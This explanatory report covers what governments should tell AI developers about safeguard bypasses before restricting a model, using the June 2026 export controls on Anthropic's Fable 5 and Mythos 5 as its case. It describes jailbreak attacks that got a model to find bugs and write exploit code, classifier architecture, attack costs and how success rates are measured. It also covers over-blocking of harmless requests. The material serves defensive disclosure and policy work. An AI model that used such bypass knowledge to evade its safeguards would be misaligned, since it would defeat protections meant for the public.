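# Government disclosure of vulnerability details to AI developers before a model is restricted

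## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model, and how can a government restrict a model?

Governments have begun to treat the most capable AI models as products that may be too dangerous to leave on the market. An official tells a company that its model is unsafe, and the company has to fix the problem, contest the finding or withdraw the model. To fix the problem or contest the finding, the company needs to know what the official found, but it may be told very little. In June 2026, the US government restricted two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

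The details a developer needs depend on the kind of flaw. The usual word for such flaws, "vulnerability", has two meanings that people in this debate often confuse.

### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

In general, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do something its makers built it to prevent. In ordinary software, the weakness is a bug, a mistake in the code that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a machine, for example. In an AI model, the weakness is usually in the safeguards, the measures that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. A user can get past these safeguards without breaking into the system, by wording a request in an unusual way so that the model gives help its developer meant to block. This way of prompting is called a jailbreak, or bypass. From here on, "vulnerability" means a weakness in a model's safeguards unless otherwise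 noted, and "software bug" means a flaw in ordinary software.

Published definitions of a vulnerability often mix flaws in an AI model with flaws in the software and hardware around it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups weaknesses in AI systems, programmers' tools and hardware together. One participant objected that the weakness is in the system around the model, and that it was wrong-headed to hold the model's developer responsible for it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) separates conventional hardware and software flaws from flaws specific to AI, but notes that an attacker can use one kind to reach the other.

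Companies do not agree on whether bypassing a model's safeguards counts as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws, and seven of those vendors ruled out reports of "attacks" that result from expected model behavior. In Britain, however, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, think that paying outsiders to report bypasses could help much as it does with software bugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

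The two meanings of vulnerability are connected when a model is itself good at finding software bugs. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models in the June 2026 case, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a limited group of cyber defenders with some of them lifted, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking ability as Mythos, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A hole in Fable's safeguards could, at worst, give any subscriber a tool for finding bugs in other people's software and writing code to exploit them, so a report about the wording of a prompt can become a national security matter.

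A bypass of a model's safeguards is not necessarily a vulnerability. It has to unlock the dangerous ability, not merely a harmless task that the safeguards also block. The model also has to remain capable while the bypass is in use, and often it doesn't. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions in normal use, but 32.3% under one bypass technique and 49% under another. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

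Capability gain is how much more a bypass lets a person do than existing tools, including other AI models, already allow. It matters a great deal for bug-finding, because defenders need to find bugs too. In July 2026 Anthropic said it wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software bugs that other widely available models cannot easily find, but does not want to block all bug-finding. On this view, the same list of bugs is alarming if only Fable 5 could have produced it, but not if a dozen other models could.

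The seriousness of a bypass can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe bug in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same bypass provides no capability gain today because scanners now detect the bug. Officials have some reason to be wary when a developer applies this test to its own product. A demonstration shows what a technique did when someone tried it, and an official may reasonably worry about what else the technique would get the model to do.

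### Safeguards, classifiers and bypasses

Some safeguards change the model itself. Refusal training teaches it to decline dangerous requests, and unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Others sit outside the model. The UK cyber centre gives classifiers as the example, in a description quoted by Parsons (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*. Developers also monitor users for signs of misuse. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers this practice too.

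A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The design by Cunningham and colleagues has two stages. The first classifier uses little computation and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more computation. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a simple formula that multiplies each of the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The system refuses when the second stage's score passes a threshold chosen by the developer. With Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

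A narrow bypass unlocks one behaviour, while a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor bypass, which only gets the model to do something that was probably harmless anyway.

Testers call a jailbreak "universal" based on its success rate, but they set different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues use the word for a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. A technique that reliably unlocks six questions out of ten is therefore universal by the first definition but not the second. An official who tells a company only that "a universal jailbreak exists" leaves out which definition was used, and the company needs to know that.

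The label also doesn't show how hard a bypass was to find. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It found 448 universal bypasses on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding a working one cost roughly $58 and $278 respectively. It found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200, but a failed search only sets a minimum. Within days, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, reported that a universal bypass had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

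### Why a bypass is not an ordinary bug

Anyone who knows the trigger for a software bug can usually set it off again, but a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards may fail on the next attempt. Researchers therefore describe safeguards by rates. When Cunningham and colleagues compared an older set of classifiers with a newer one, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old set and 2 in 226,000 against the new, about half the rate. Researchers also measure how long an attacker needs. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK's AI Security Institute that the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although his team broke every system it tested.

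"Fixed" also means something different for a model than for conventional software. Anthropic's repair after the June 2026 restriction blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That would hardly count as a patch for a conventional bug, but it is a good result for a safeguard. Someone still has to judge whether it is good enough.

Developers also rarely have a line of code to correct. *Threat Modeling for AI* points out that programmers write the logic of ordinary software, but a model infers its logic from data, which makes its decisions hard to explain and validate. A bypass exploits a corner case in that inferred logic. Developers usually respond by training a classifier on examples of the bad behaviour and testing whether it also catches variations. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because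 some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier for a single narrow technique in under three weeks, which supports their view for that technique but is little evidence about universal ones.

Tightening a safeguard also blocks more harmless requests, a drawback that software patches normally lack. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the first days after release, the question "What is protein?" could trigger a block. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the government's concern flags harmless coding and debugging work more often than the previous one did. Users press for looser safeguards, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports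 that the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026.

Better engineering can reduce this trade-off. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation, and was also harder to break. But their tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few innocent users need what the classifier blocks. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A government that demands a fix in that field is therefore also deciding, even if unintentionally, how much legitimate work the model will refuse.

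### How governments restrict a model

A restriction is an official order, or a request backed by the threat of one, that limits who may use a model or takes it off the market. The United States imposed a restriction through export controls in June 2026, the first known American use of export control authority of this kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company for a named item by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Such rules can cover foreigners inside the country as well as abroad, so a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to shut everyone out. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Market surveillance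 powers, found in product safety law and the EU's AI Act, let regulators order a product's withdrawal. Officials can also ask a company to delay or limit a release, and the company may feel unable to refuse.

### What a government can disclose

A government that restricts a model can tell the developer that it has a concern, what the technical evidence is, how severe it judges the flaw to be, and what would end the restriction. It can disclose any of these without the others.

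Officials may disclose only the fact of a concern, meaning that they believe the model has a flaw, and perhaps its general type. This is enough for the developer to comply with an order but gives it almost no help in fixing the flaw, since every model has some bypasses and the developer would have to guess which one the officials mean.

Technical evidence consists of what the developer needs to see the flaw, which means the prompts, the answers and the version of the model. Because bypasses work at a certain rate, it also includes the number of failed attempts. A government may have good reason to keep this material from the public, since working prompts would help attackers. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a test in which its investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots. It withheld the prompts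 and did not say which company's model had produced which answer, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. Sending working prompts privately to the developer would help the one party able to repair the safeguard, so secrecy toward the public is not in itself a reason for secrecy toward the company.

The judgement of severity is the government's opinion of how much harm the flaw could do, with its reasons. Sharing the evidence does not settle how severe the flaw is. After the June restriction, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said he had seen the research and it showed no unique capabilities to justify such a reaction, while the presidential adviser David Sacks could not understand how anyone might call the bypass "not 'serious'". Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* reports both remarks. A developer that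 knows only the government's conclusion cannot tell whether officials saw something it missed or weighed the same facts differently.

Lifting criteria are the stated conditions for ending a restriction. They might require the safeguards to block the reported technique at a minimum rate, or the model to pass a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models. Without them, a developer can have all the evidence, repair the flaw and still not know whether the repair is enough to end the restriction.

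In US law, pre-deprivation process is the notice and chance to respond that a government owes someone before it takes away a protected interest. In software security, coordinated vulnerability disclosure means that the finder of a bug reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, keeps the details from attackers while the maker prepares the fix. It lasts a few months under the older norms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

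## What was Anthropic told before its models were restricted in June 2026?

US officials first raised the bypass with Anthropic on 12 June 2026, the day they restricted its models. Nobody disputes that the two sides talked by phone before the order, but they disagree about how long they talked, what officials asked for and how much officials explained. The documentary evidence is mainly two letters from the Commerce Department, Anthropic's statements and a post on X by Sacks, the presidential adviser. Most of the other details come from officials and people close to Anthropic who spoke to reporters anonymously during the dispute, when both had reason to present their own side favorably.

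### Before the order

The government was familiar with the models before their public release. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on whether officials approved the release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company says the government approved it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says only that officials heard about the plan several times and did not object.

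According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that the company had given Mythos to a foreign entity that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the customer, a telecommunications company, without any such threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an agreed list of 111 trusted ones and told officials afterwards, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If the Post is right, officials had concerns besides the bypass, and if they told Anthropic only about the bypass, they disclosed only part of their case against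 it.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable's safeguards and found a way around them. Their method got the model to carry out a routine defensive coding request that the safeguards were supposed to block.

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" but give no date, and Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon first made contact. That is the most important date in the case because it would show how long Anthropic had the details before the government called. There is decent evidence that Anthropic had them before the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in its *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately sent her the research paper for comment and that nobody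 expected an export control.

The finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Herrera and Nolan, he mentioned the bypass on Thursday 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. At the officials' suggestion, he took it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different version in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon will not discuss the matter. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning, but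 does not say what the companies reported.

### The calls on 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response. Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that the request came around noon, that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior people in the meantime.

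Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a broad one that would switch off all the safeguards. The officials were not persuaded and pressed him to withdraw the model and work with them on the problem. A senior White House official quoted by Cai and Haslett said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

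The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 pm.

The two sides describe the hours before the letter very differently.

| | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| How long the talks lasted | A call at 1 pm gave the company 90 minutes (Axios) | Hours of talks, beginning early on Friday (Axios); "begging them for hours" (Cai and Haslett) |
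| What officials wanted | Both models taken down, with no offer to work together (Cai and Haslett) | A voluntary withdrawal and joint work on the flaw (Cai and Haslett), or a fix or a withdrawal (Sacks) |
| What they explained | Verbal evidence of one narrow bypass (Anthropic) | The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett) |
| How Anthropic responded | It disputed the risk but did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios) | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) |

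The disagreement over time is smaller than it looks, because "hours" can describe the whole afternoon and "90 minutes" the period from the ultimatum to its deadline. The ultimatum came at 1 pm, the deadline ran out at 2:30, and the letter arrived almost three hours after that. Axios's source at Anthropic accepts that Amodei and others spoke to officials after hearing that the export rules were coming. The claim of long talks early on Friday is harder to reconcile with the officials' complaint that they could not reach Amodei, though they may have been talking to his colleagues.

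A person close to Anthropic said the company received the deadline "with no details on the actual threat". That may be true of the first call, but it overstates how little Anthropic was told that day. The company's public statement that evening acknowledged that the government had given it verbal evidence of a potential bypass, and described what the bypass did.

Sacks's account also needs some caution because it is second-hand, though he is well connected. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, in which he says he has talked to people inside and outside government and is setting out "what I believe to be true". He claims that Amodei refused, which is stronger than what the White House official told Cai and Haslett. The official said that Amodei asked for time and information and would not commit. Since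 that statement comes from the government's side, it is fairly good evidence that Amodei thought he had not heard enough.

Herrera and Nolan also report that Anthropic could choose between a fix and a withdrawal, but the new classifier took weeks, and in an afternoon the company could only take the models down. Still, Anthropic seems to have known how to avoid the order. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the restriction would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". If that is right, a temporary pause would have been enough, and Amodei lacked a reason for one that he found convincing.

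The NSA's reported role is vague. A White House official said that officials had run Amazon's findings past the agency, which could mean anything from a quick reading of the paper to a repeat of the experiment. The difference matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to argue. If the NSA repeated the experiment, it would have its own prompts, outputs and failure counts to share, but if it only read the paper, it would have just an opinion about a document that Anthropic already held.

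### What the letter said

Lutnick sent Amodei an "is informed" letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts covered, including moving a model from one foreign country to another and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, even an Anthropic employee. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

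Lutnick wrote very little about why the models were restricted. Reuters, which saw a copy of his letter, reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the regulation lets the department impose a licence requirement in this way if there is an unacceptable risk of that kind. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick asserted that this condition was met but gave no facts to show it.

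The letter left out several details a developer would want. Harvard Law Review notes that it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use, which the legal definition of controlled technology seems to call for. The letter also appears not to have mentioned the bypass. Anthropic's statement that evening described the bypass as "our understanding" of the government's concern, which would be odd wording if the letter had named one.

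Officials told Anthropic by phone about a hole in Fable's safeguards, while Lutnick's letter the same day raised concerns about who might get hold of the models. A company working from the letter alone would have checked its customer lists and identity checks and had no reason to change its classifiers. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards by design, so a hole in those safeguards doesn't obviously explain why Mythos 5 was included.

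The White House may have had another concern that Anthropic was not told about. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He relied on one anonymous source and could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarises Semafor as saying that the group had used the bypass Amazon found, which goes further than Albergotti's article. A suspicion of Chinese access would fit the letter's wording better than the bypass does, but this is weak evidence because the wording follows the regulation. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass and the export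 controls. If the White House did have this suspicion and it affected the decision, Anthropic was responding to only some of the government's concerns that afternoon.

### From the letter to the end of the controls

The detailed technical talks began after the restriction. Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington over the weekend, and the Commerce Department met three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday 15 June. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that representatives had also held virtual meetings with officials about specific security issues. Herrera and Nolan report that these talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. They also cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

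On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask when anyone in the executive branch had first told the developer of the concern, and through what channel. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, whether the developer had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to address it, and what specific criteria would lead the department to cancel the requirement. They asked for answers by 26 June.

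On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that it had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he did not elaborate, and it was unclear how the company had addressed the government's concerns. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted.

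Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the worry was that the wrong people would get hold of a powerful hacking tool, because the government had approved Mythos 5's users by name, whereas anyone could subscribe to Fable 5.

Talks had moved up to senior level, with Amodei in the background. His co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Fortune (2026). On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that he was withdrawing the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's explanation the same day instead described the bypass and the new classifier that blocks it.

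### What Anthropic lacked

Anthropic knew by early afternoon that officials had a concern, and learned during the calls that it involved a bypass of Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic also had much of the technical evidence, but it came from Amazon. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had checked that other public models could do what Fable did in the report. This weakens the simplest version of the complaint, that the government shut down a product without letting its maker see the flaw. It may also explain why officials said so little. If they knew that Amazon had already told Anthropic, they may have thought it unnecessary to repeat the details and taken Amodei's request for more information as stalling.

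Anthropic had no confirmation that the report it held was the government's evidence, or all of it. In its statement, it said it believed the report was the basis for the restrictions and understood that one bypass had reached the government. It could not tell whether the five other companies had reported anything different or whether the NSA had added evidence of its own. A developer in that position can rebut the report it holds without addressing the evidence that persuaded the officials.

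Anthropic took some time to assess even the report that was shared with it. On 12 June, the night of the order, it described a demonstration in which Fable had identified a small number of minor, previously known software bugs. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the report and evidence with the government and Amazon, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a bug. Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, so its conclusion didn't change. But the fuller description is somewhat more worrying, and officials who knew about the exploit code would have had reason to find the first one too reassuring.

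Anthropic also had the evidence by luck, because the finder was an investor and business partner that chose to share it. If an intelligence agency or a competitor had found the bypass and told only the government, Anthropic would have had to work from what officials said on the phone and a letter about military intelligence.

The bigger gap was the government's reasoning about severity. Anthropic received only the conclusion, in phrases such as "national security threat". Some of the reasoning came out later, when an administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, Amodei's main argument, that other models could find the same bugs, did not address the government's concern. He was judging the bypass by what it had produced so far, while the official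 was judging it by the power of the model behind the safeguards. Perhaps neither would have persuaded the other. But officials could have explained that they were using a different test without revealing a single prompt, so protecting sensitive techniques is not a good reason for not doing so.

The clearest gap in what Anthropic was told was what it had to do to get the restriction lifted. Lutnick's first letter left the requirement in force until further notice. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had dealt with the safety issue, and officials told the company much the same in private, according to Fortune. Neither Sacks nor the officials said what would count as dealing with it. That could have meant anything from blocking Amazon's technique, which a company could do in weeks, to building the unbreakable safeguards that some officials reportedly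 wanted, which a company might never manage. Anthropic trained a classifier against the specific behaviour in the report, and the government accepted the result. Anthropic has published how often the new classifier blocks the technique, but its account of the repair doesn't mention a rate that officials had asked it to reach.

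## What must a developer be told to reproduce and fix a reported flaw?

In June 2026, Anthropic could work from Amazon's paper, but a developer whose only source is the government depends on what officials include in their report.

AI companies already tell outsiders what to include when reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary bugs in its websites and apps, has reporters supply at least the type and severity of the bug, its location, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it and some proof, such as a script or screen recording. Reports of jailbreaks go to a separate address, "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". In its bounty programme for security bugs, Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the bug. A developer that can't reproduce a bypass can only guess at what to repair and can't check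 whether the repair worked.

### Running the same test

A developer needs more than a model's name to fix a reported flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms or proposed formats for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, nine of them at AI developers. The developers explained that a model such as Claude comes in several versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. To repair a flaw, they need to know the version, the access route and, because local laws differ, the location. Most of the forms collect only the model's name.

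Safeguards can vary between products, so the tester has to specify which one was tested. A test on Mythos 5, for example, may reveal little about Fable 5's safeguards. The tester should also give the date and time so the developer can work out which version was running. Companies change hosted models without users noticing, and a flaw may disappear before anyone at the company looks for it.

The tester's settings also affect the result. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and any tools the model could use, such as a web browser or a program for running code. If the tester gave the model tools and the developer's engineers test it without them, the engineers may conclude that the bypass doesn't work.

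The developer most needs the exact prompts, including any earlier messages that set up the bypass, because a bypass depends on its wording. It also needs the model's full answers, since models often perform worse under a bypass. An answer that alarms an official may be wrong or useless, and only a specialist who reads it in full can tell.

A session identifier can replace much of this, because the developer can use it to find the exchange in its own logs. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to collect these identifiers. Anthropic has its bounty testers use special email addresses and label their traffic, which makes their reports easier to confirm, and government testers could do the same. But logs expire, so an official who reports a flaw two months after the test may have to send the transcript. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be retained for 30 days,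 partly so that it can study jailbreaks.

The tester doesn't need to explain why the bypass works. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that outsiders often can't know whether a flaw comes from the training data or the system prompt, especially in closed systems.

### Counting the attempts

A developer can't estimate how often a bypass works without knowing how many times the tester tried it. Suppose a government laboratory finds wording that gets a fictional model, Heron, to do a task its maker blocks. If an official phones the maker and says only that the method worked, the maker can't tell whether it works rarely or almost every time.

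If the laboratory tried the bypass only once, its result is consistent with almost any success rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. For one success in one attempt, that range is 2.5% to 100%. For 19 successes in 20 attempts, it narrows to roughly 75% to 99.9%, and the developer knows the bypass is reliable.

Testers also need to report the wordings that failed. If the laboratory tried 400 wordings once each and reported only the one that worked, the developer would not know that the success may have been a fluke. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a related problem. If a model's answers vary randomly and researchers count a prompt as a success whenever at least one attempt works, they can raise the success rate of any bypass by making more attempts. A method that works in 10% of attempts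 would score 88% with 20 tries per prompt.

Suppose Heron's engineers try the method ten times and it fails every time. If they have heard only that "it worked", they can conclude little, because a method that works in 26% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If they know about the 19 successes in 20, they can conclude that the two sides must be running different tests, because even at a true success rate of 75%, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a million times. The engineers ask and learn that the laboratory used the programming interface with a long-reasoning mode switched on. They change their set-up and succeed 17 times in 20.

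Under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty programme, a report that an attacker can hijack someone else's AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Five successes in five attempts would be decent evidence of that, since an attack with a success rate just under 50% would achieve this only about 3% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and the threshold would suit them badly because someone using a jailbreak can keep trying, whereas someone hijacking a stranger's agent may get only one chance. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

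### Showing that a fix works

Heron's maker trains a new classifier and wants to show that the method now works less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability that n attempts all fail would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 299. The maker therefore needs about 300 failed attempts in a row. Twenty failures in a row would show only that the rate is probably below 14%. If one attempt succeeds, the maker needs about 470 attempts in total to support the same claim.

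The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the engineers turn the randomness down to zero, the model will give much the same answer every time, and 300 runs will give little more information than one. The 300 runs also test only the reported prompt, which an attacker will reword. A better test would include variations of the prompt, some of which the laboratory withholds so that the maker can't train the classifier on them.

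Whether a success rate below 1% is low enough depends on the other safeguards. Someone who can make 100 attempts at a 1% rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the maker's monitoring closes the account after five attempts, the chance is about 5%. Officials should therefore choose the acceptable rate before the repair begins, along with the number of attempts and what counts as a success. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards after the June restriction and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account gives the 99% figure for its repair but not the number of attempts.

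### Harm, misuse and who else knows

The developer also needs to know what harm officials fear, because "a cyber risk" could refer to almost anything in a long transcript. If officials provide a specific claim and the output that supports it, the developer can check whether the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic needed Amazon's report to make its comparison with other models in June, and a description over the phone would hardly have been enough.

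If officials have seen criminals or spies using the bypass, the developer needs to know roughly when and how. It can then search its logs for the same pattern, close the accounts and find out what the attackers obtained. Without this information, it might repair the safeguard but leave the attackers on its service, where they could use any other bypasses they know. If officials worry about exposing an intelligence source, a range of dates or a description of the traffic might be enough.

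The more people know the method, the faster the developer has to act. The developer may have to block it crudely within hours if it is on social media, but has time for a careful repair if only a government laboratory knows it. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that, to decide what to handle first, they need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers coordinate on bugs, ask this on their forms. Officials should also tell the developer whether the method works on other companies' models and whether they have warned those companies.

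Finally, the developer needs a contact who can answer questions about the flaw. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, written for organisations that receive bug reports, recommends letting people report anonymously but also giving them the option to leave contact details, so that the team handling the report can ask for more information. Heron's engineers worked out the cause of their ten failures by asking the laboratory one question, which a minister's office probably couldn't have answered.

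### What the published templates leave out

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, explores how far methods for disclosing software bugs can work for AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it recommends that companies inviting reports define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. Professional Security reports that the suggestions draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. They concern how to run a programme, so a company would still have to write its own list of what a report should contain.

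FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, requires only six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The steps to reproduce the flaw, the statistics, the session identifier and the evidence files are optional. The researchers made this compromise because people who report flaws want short forms and the organisations that receive the reports want detail. Following an earlier paper from 2025, the tool accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including bypasses. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The team has not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

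The optional fields are the ones a developer most needs for a repair. Leaving them optional is reasonable for volunteers, who might otherwise give up, but a government that is about to take a product off the market can be expected to fill them in. US agencies themselves ask others for detailed reports. Longpre and colleagues counted 18 to 20 required fields on the form for reporting security incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA's checklist for sharing information about AI incidents covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected.

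Neither Anthropic's minimum list nor FLARE-AI's fields include a test of whether the flaw is fixed, because a developer that decides this for itself doesn't need one from the reporter. A government that makes the decision would have to include a test in its report.

### When a fix would remove something useful

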